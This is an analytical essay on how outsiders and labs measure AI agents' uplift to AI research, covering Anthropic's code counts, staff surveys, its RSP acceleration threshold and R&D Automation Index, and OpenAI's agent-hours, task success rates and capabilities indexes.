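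| Elasticity σ | Uplift if code output rises 8-fold | Uplift if code output rises 45-fold | Coding speedup behind a 45-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 550 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 45 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 23 |

So outsiders can infer less about uplift from the bigger number. Anthropic could narrow the range by reporting the share of their time that researchers still spend coding, which would be about 4% in the top row and 96% in the bottom row.

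The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa thinks agents probably speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, which lowers his estimate of the uplift implied by the eightfold increase to between 2.3 and 2.7. Agents' code may also be longer, as it was in METR's first trial. Using data from ten of the trial's developers, Kwa estimates that it was about 1.8 times as long, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing by 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase to a factor of 4.4 and the uplift to around 2.

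Finally, Kwa assumes that researchers spend their hours where they achieve the most, but he has doubts about this. His colleagues at METR generate a lot of code they would never write by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and coding with agents may be more fun than coding by hand. On the other hand, he leaves out the help AI gives with work other than coding. His best guess is an uplift of about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

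### The survey of research staff

In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams. It asked how their output with Mythos Preview compared with their output without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much.

The condition about projects is good because it excludes work that people took on only because AI made it easy, such as the 800 fixes. It should therefore produce a lower number than a question about their current work. But "output" is vague, and one researcher may take it to mean experiments while another takes it to mean findings. METR, whose own survey asked about speed and value separately, thinks value is closer to what matters.

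Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4. It suspects that many respondents didn't think carefully about the details of the question or their own biases, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Still, it considers the answers plausible. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized a different staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A poll of 130 people is reasonably large, but a larger sample doesn't fix problems with framing.

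In another survey, Anthropic asked 18 staff whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic reports that one thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on the software around the model. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

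The two surveys are compatible, because an agent that does three quarters of a job under close supervision can multiply a researcher's output without being able to do the job alone. But they give very different impressions, so a company that published only one would mislead readers.

### From a fourfold uplift to less than double the progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, it therefore had to decide whether a fourfold uplift meant that the pace of progress had doubled, and it concluded that the pace had not.

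The system card's argument starts from the survey of technical staff, whose answers gave a geometric mean uplift of about 4. Anthropic argues that doubling the number of researchers, or what each of them produces, wouldn't double progress if everything else stayed the same, because returns to research effort diminish. Everything else includes computing power, which researchers need to test promising ideas at scale. Anthropic therefore converts the uplift into a progress multiplier using the elasticity of progress to researcher output, which is the percentage by which progress speeds up when researchers produce 1% more. Its best estimates of this elasticity gave a multiplier below 2. It estimated that reaching 2 would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40.

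The system card doesn't state the elasticity, but it is possible to work back to it. If

progress multiplier = uplift^ε,

then 40^ε = 2 and ε is about 0.19. A fourfold uplift would speed up progress by only about 30%. Other estimates of the exponent on labor lead to quite different conclusions:

| Source of the exponent | Exponent ε | Speedup from a fourfold uplift | Uplift needed for a speedup of 2 |
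|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Anthropic's system card | 0.19 | 1.3 | 40 |
| Ho and Whitfill's spending shares | 0.33 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Worked out from OpenAI's staff survey | 0.41 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Greenblatt's rule of thumb | 0.55 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

With Greenblatt's exponent, an uplift of 4 would already have more than doubled the speed of research, so Anthropic's conclusion in April depended mainly on an elasticity that outsiders couldn't check.

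Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as progress. The last three exponents apply to the speed of research, while Anthropic was estimating overall progress. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that research supplies two fifths of progress and nothing else speeds up. Research must then go 3.5 times as fast to double overall progress, since 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 = 2. That takes an uplift of about 45 with Ho and Whitfill's exponent, which is close to Anthropic's 40, and about 10 with Greenblatt's. Anthropic's number is therefore defensible, but only if the exponent is low and a large share of progress doesn't depend on research.

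Anthropic also had more direct evidence. Its models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them much. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff reported several major discoveries by the model. Anthropic followed these up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only claims of success, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed. A count of finished work wouldn't show whether an idea came from the model or from a person.

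By November, METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to interviews and internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, its multiplier is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. That would require an uplift of more than 15 with the exponent implied by the April system card, but only 2.7 with Greenblatt's. So either agents had become several times more useful since March, or progress depends on labor more than Anthropic had assumed.

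The benchmarks may also overstate the acceleration. The index covers well-specified tasks, and METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range because of Anthropic's redactions.

Even so, several people now think the threshold is close or has already been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic has already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She quotes a filing in which Anthropic says it "may imminently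 meet" that threshold.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much AI research and development AI itself performs, rather than counting output. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this along with how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power.

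*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them into a tree with 542 nodes, of which 378 are the most detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned an automation level.

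The levels, AL0 to AL5, come from the scale Epoch AI proposed in June. The last column below applies them to debugging sparse attention code.

| Level | Epoch AI's label | How the researcher would fix a bug |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | She finds and fixes it herself |
| AL1 | Marginal | She asks AI what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists | AI drafts parts of the fix, and she directs the work and checks everything |
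| AL3 | Collaborates | AI rewrites large parts of the code while she decides what to try and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | She asks for a fix, corrects the AI's course if necessary and approves the result |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI finds and fixes the bug with little or no involvement from her |

In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

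The rise from 1% to 26% could reflect a fairly even improvement that carried many tasks across one boundary, rather than a 26-fold increase in automation. Suppose the tasks' true levels of automation follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. If 26% of tasks are above the boundary for AL4, about 91% are above the boundary for AL3, which agrees with Anthropic's figures. The average task then needed to move up only 0.84 of a level for the share at AL4 or higher to rise from 1% to 26%. Another 0.84 would bring that share to about 85%. Even with steady improvement, the share would rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so extending the recent slope in a straight line would be a mistake.

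### How much of the value is in the 26%

The share of "the work" that Claude leads also depends on how much weight each category gets. Claude leads about 98 of the 378 detailed categories, or about 26% if all categories count equally. Weighting them by the number of tasks, the hours people spend or the value of the results could each give a different share.

Equal weights would make the result depend on how finely someone divides the work. If AI leads one category out of ten, its share is 10%. Splitting that category into three raises the share to three out of twelve, or 25%, although the work hasn't changed. Epoch AI divided its own list more finely around tasks that need research taste, because people disagree most about those, so weighting its tasks equally would make taste count for more than it would in a coarser list.

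Weighting by hours avoids this, but hours don't measure value either. Take a laboratory with 100 tasks of equal length. Five of them, such as choosing the main research direction and deciding which method to use in the next large training run, determine half of the value. The other 95 share the rest, so each contributes about 0.53%. If AI leads 26 of the ordinary tasks, it leads

26 × 0.53% ≈ 14%

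of the value. If it leads all five important tasks and 21 of the others, it leads 50% + 21 × 0.53%, or about 61%. The index would be 26% in both laboratories. The first of them is probably more like Anthropic, given its view that people still have the advantage in choosing problems.

The July records raise a further problem because they cover work by people who already had agents. Suppose AI leads 10 of the 100 tasks that researchers would have done anyway, and the researchers add 22 easy tasks because agents can do them. AI then leads 32 of 122 tasks, or 26%. That figure accurately describes the work done in July, but AI leads only 10% of the original tasks. Anthropic could check for this effect by also rating a list of tasks from before 2025.

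Another weakness is that Claude rates its own contribution. A separate judge model may catch careless ratings, but it may share Claude's idea of what it means to lead a task. Having the researchers who did the work rate a sample would show how far their ratings differ from Claude's. Anthropic describes the index as a prototype and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

### What the index adds to a code count

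The index has advantages over counting code. It can include research that produces no code, such as choosing an experiment or interpreting a surprising result. Longer code doesn't raise it, since a fix is one task whether it takes 50 lines or 500. It also distinguishes a researcher who directs an agent through every step from one who asks for a result and approves it, which a count of merged code can't do.

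With 378 categories, the index could also show where people still do most of the work. A company might find that agents lead the debugging of training code but only assist in deciding which ideas to test in a large run. If so, better evidence for those decisions would help the company more than even faster coding agents. It could not learn this from a code count, whether the count was 8 times or 45 times the old level.

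A code count reflects speed, but the index ignores it. The index counts an agent as leading a task whether it finishes in an hour or a week, and whether it does the task better or worse than a person would have. Epoch AI warns that its ratings are quite subjective, and that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. A list of human tasks would then miss much of what matters. If a company published its ratings by category, with the hours and computing power behind each, outsiders could choose their own weights.

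## OpenAI's reports on agent hours, experiments and task success

OpenAI publishes more detail than Anthropic about how its researchers use agents, mostly in two reports from September and November 2026. In the November report, OpenAI divides its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include the hours agents run and the money they cost. Process measures include how often agents finish a task. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments, and a capabilities index that combines AI models' scores on many tests. Outputs reflect the value of research more closely than inputs do, but it is harder to tell how much agents contributed to them.

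| | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | 3.1 workdays per human workday | 5.7 workdays per researcher per day |
| Daily use by the median researcher | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 (October) |
| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | Success generally rose from January to July | Agents finished 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March |
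| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | Over half of successes needed human help | Agents finished 35% unaided in October, up from 13% in March |

### Agent hours and spending

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours. A researcher could reach that figure with three agents running during office hours, or with one running day and night. OpenAI reports that before June, its research organization's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the later figure of 5.7 and reports that more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

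Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warns against concluding that research is three times faster. Running time measures how long agents work, and a better agent can finish the same task sooner. If a new agent fixes a bug in one hour that took the old one eight, the researcher benefits, but the count falls from one workday to an eighth of a workday. An agent that spends 16 hours overnight repeating a failed fix adds two workdays to the count.

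Spending has the same problem. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily use in October was 62% above September's, which puts September at about $1,480. OpenAI explains that the figure can rise because of more activity, a switch to more expensive models or a change in how the agents work. Between the two reports, running time rose about 1.8 times and median spending about fourfold, so an hour of agent time probably became roughly twice as expensive. This comparison is rough because the running time is an average and the spending is a median. The dollar amounts use the prices OpenAI charges customers, and The Rundown AI points out that they don't show what OpenAI pays to run the agents.

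Spending can still be evidence of value. If a team had to pay for its agents out of the same budget as its experiments, spending $2,400 a day on agents would suggest that it expected at least that much benefit. But a researcher who doesn't pay has a reason to keep adding agents until the last one is almost useless. Even a team that pays can be wrong about the benefit, as the developers in METR's study were about their speed.

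### How OpenAI judges success

For the September report, OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts and judges the tasks researchers gave to other agents. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes when counting successes. It also left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November figures use an updated method and count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

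Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate substantially. Suppose a third of all tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest. Their success rate on all tasks could then be anywhere from 31% to 64%. The missing tasks are also probably not typical. When an agent repairs a crashed training run, people can check whether the run works again. When it explains why a model with sparse attention did worse, nobody may know for months whether the explanation is right. The success rate therefore probably describes engineering better than it describes interpretation.

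A task counts as a success if the agent did what someone asked. If a researcher asks an agent to compare two small models and the agent does it correctly, the task is a success even if her idea turns out to be bad. This avoids one fault of software failure rates, since a sound negative result can count as a success. But the measure gives a well-run test of a bad idea the same weight as a well-run test of a breakthrough like the Transformer.

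The rates also vary by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the lower figure as a 75% failure rate, which is too pessimistic because some of the remaining tasks may have succeeded with human help.

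Serving code is ordinary software engineering with fairly clear goals, such as giving the same answers faster. Agents' low success there means that a clear specification isn't enough to make work easy for them. But the serving tasks may have been longer, so the two rates don't show which kind of work is harder when tasks are equally long.

A high success rate doesn't guarantee much value either. If five checks out of 100 involve a fault that would ruin a training run, an agent that succeeds at 79 checks might catch all five faults or none. A company would need to know which faults the agent missed and how much damage they did.

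### When researchers change what they delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months doesn't by itself show how much more reliable agents became. An example with two kinds of task shows how much such a change can affect the success rate. Its October success rates are OpenAI's for monitoring and serving code, and the other numbers are invented.

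| | Monitoring tasks | Serving code tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10% of tasks, 50% succeed | 90% of tasks, 20% succeed | 23% |
| October | 39% of tasks, 79% succeed | 61% of tasks, 25% succeed | 46% |
| October agents on March's mix of tasks | 10% of tasks, 79% succeed | 90% of tasks, 25% succeed | 30% |

In this example, better agents alone would have raised the success rate by only 7 points. Researchers produced the other 16 points, perhaps sensibly, by delegating more of the work that agents do well.

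The measured trend could overstate or understate the real change in task success. OpenAI's September report found a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring, which would raise the overall success rate. It also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length partly corrects for this, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than one in March, in which case the trend understates the improvement. OpenAI could weight each month's success rates by a fixed mix of tasks, or test new agents on a sample of old tasks.

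The 46% also isn't comparable with the 26% of research and development work that Claude led at Anthropic in August. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's index weights tasks by the time people spend on them, and Claude can lead a task under human supervision. OpenAI counts only delegated tasks and requires the agent to finish unaided. For example, if OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would finish 23% of all such tasks.

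In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The definition is also easier to meet than it may sound. It allows people to steer the agent, so a system could meet it with a low rate of unaided success. It also covers only well-defined tasks, for which someone has already made many of the choices.

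### Lines of code and experiments

OpenAI counts lines of code changed as an output, but in September it described the amount of code as easy to collect and hard to interpret, because nobody knows how it relates to research progress. Anthropic's code count has the same weakness. Counting changed lines may add another weakness, since an agent that rewrites the same function three times can change three times as many lines.

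Counting experiments comes closer to measuring research. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. It has risen with both the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company's compute, so the agents' share of the increase is hard to isolate, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out.

The average number of experiments per active experimenter can also mislead, because it can fall while the total rises. Suppose an active experimenter is anyone who runs at least one experiment, and ten people run ten each. If agents then enable ten colleagues who had never run experiments to run four each, the laboratory's total rises from 100 to 140, but the average falls from 10 to 7. Reporting the total alongside the average would show both changes.

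In August, OpenAI also restricted its Astra-class models, and experiments on other models took up most of the freed computing power. The record count therefore came while researchers had less access to one of the company's newest models. Small tests on older models may have replaced fewer, larger ones. The count can't show whether this happened, because it would rise even if the new tests were less informative.

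In research, a finished experiment is closer to an input, because its value depends on what people learn from it and do next, whereas an engineer would see it as an output. OpenAI accepts that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as measures like these, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### A capabilities index as a measure of research

OpenAI's third output measure is its own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on Epoch AI's scale, and GPT-5 scores 150. Models eventually answer nearly every question on a single benchmark correctly, so it stops tracking progress, but an index can continue as people add harder tests.

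Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics tests. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If aⱼ is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models that took different tests, provided the tests overlap enough.

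This index comes closest of all OpenAI's measures to capturing the value of capabilities research, because it measures how good the resulting models are. If 99 experiments fail and one leads to a much better model, the index rises by whatever that one contributed. Longer agent runs and more code don't raise it on their own. The index also reflects research taste, since a laboratory that chooses better problems should end up with better models. Negative results can raise it too, if they free computing power for ideas that work.

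But a capabilities index leaves out research with other aims. EconoTimes reports that between January and September, OpenAI's research effort increased most in absolute terms in safety and alignment. The tally of contributions there, measured in workweeks, rose by 77%, partly because of new hires and a security incident in July. If that work made models safer but no better at benchmarks, the index would not reflect it.

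The benchmarks also favor tasks with clear answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on the ECI with OpenAI's data on real tasks. The ECI implied that the best models on September 1 could finish tasks that take a human 26.7 hours, with 80% success. This was 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data, which was about 12 minutes.

That gap depends heavily on the 80% threshold. Agents finished almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so a threshold of 50% would give a much longer time than 12 minutes. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If one request in five can't succeed, even a perfect agent only just reaches 80%. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a rise in the index as an equal rise in the ability to do research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from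 August, similarly finds that the best agents performed poorly on open-ended research.

### Why the index lags

An index rises only after research has produced a better model. Suppose new agents double the speed of small experiments in August. The number of experiments rises that month, and the researcher working on sparse attention finds an improvement in September. Larger tests take until December, and the company trains its next large model until March, when its internal index rises. A public index rises when the company releases the model in May, so the public index then reflects the help of agents that are nine months old.

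Public indexes lag further because companies keep some models internal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI), argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have seen a jump at Mythos but no other change of pace. Including the internal models makes the acceleration clear, and newer ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the old pace to 1.9.

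Measurement error adds to the delay. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 132.3 in May 2024 to 154.0 in November 2025, or about 1.2 points a month. The interval around the November score runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so it spans more than five months of progress. Combining many models makes the trend more precise than any single score, but a company that adopts a new agent one quarter can't expect to detect the effect in the next quarter.

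### Whether progress has accelerated

Epoch AI has nevertheless found a clear acceleration over longer periods. Its April report covers four measures: the ECI, the length of software tasks models can finish in METR's tests, the mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each curve predicted later results.

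Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, although Epoch AI had little data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can train models on the results. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

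In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI to April 2024, after which the best score grew almost twice as fast. Coding agents are very unlikely to have caused this, since engineers at Anthropic, for example, merged no more code per day in 2024 than in 2021. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which people developed. Scores on an index can therefore start growing nearly twice as fast without much help from AI, so a second acceleration of similar size isn't by itself evidence that agents caused it.

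### Separating AI help from people and compute

The index doesn't show what caused a rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company normally uses 4 times as much training compute each year and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient. Its effective compute grows 12-fold, and the index rises by a fixed amount for each 12-fold increase. If the index rises by twice that amount one year, effective compute has grown 12 × 12 = 144-fold. The company could have used 4 times the compute with algorithms 36 times as efficient, or 48 times the compute with algorithms 3 times as efficient. Even if algorithms explain the whole change, the company may have improved them by hiring more researchers, giving them more compute for experiments or providing better agents.

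People had this difficulty with Mythos Preview in the spring. Anthropic credited the jump in capability to human research, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests larger training runs as another likely factor. If the compute was above its trend, the faster pace might not last. The essay also says Anthropic may have optimized for its own benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also cautioned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an increase in compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

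Outsiders couldn't settle this from the scores, but METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that access made METR confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. Its figure of 80% for AI's share is still a judgment, and it notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

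METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the index is built and analyzed. The estimate for Anthropic alone is higher than the one that includes other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

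A company can learn more by tracing a successful model's main ideas to their sources. OpenAI did some of this in interviews for its November report. According to The Rundown AI, interviewees said that people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about agents' research judgment and "AI slop", but one had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

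This approach suits heavy-tailed research because it looks at ideas that ended up in a major model instead of weighting every experiment equally. But people may misremember who suggested what, and the interviews covered only a sample of ideas. Recording who had an idea can also hide how much agents helped to carry it out. If a person thought of an improvement and agents cut the time needed to test it from two months to a week, the person still gets credit for the idea, although without the agents it might not have been ready in time for that model.
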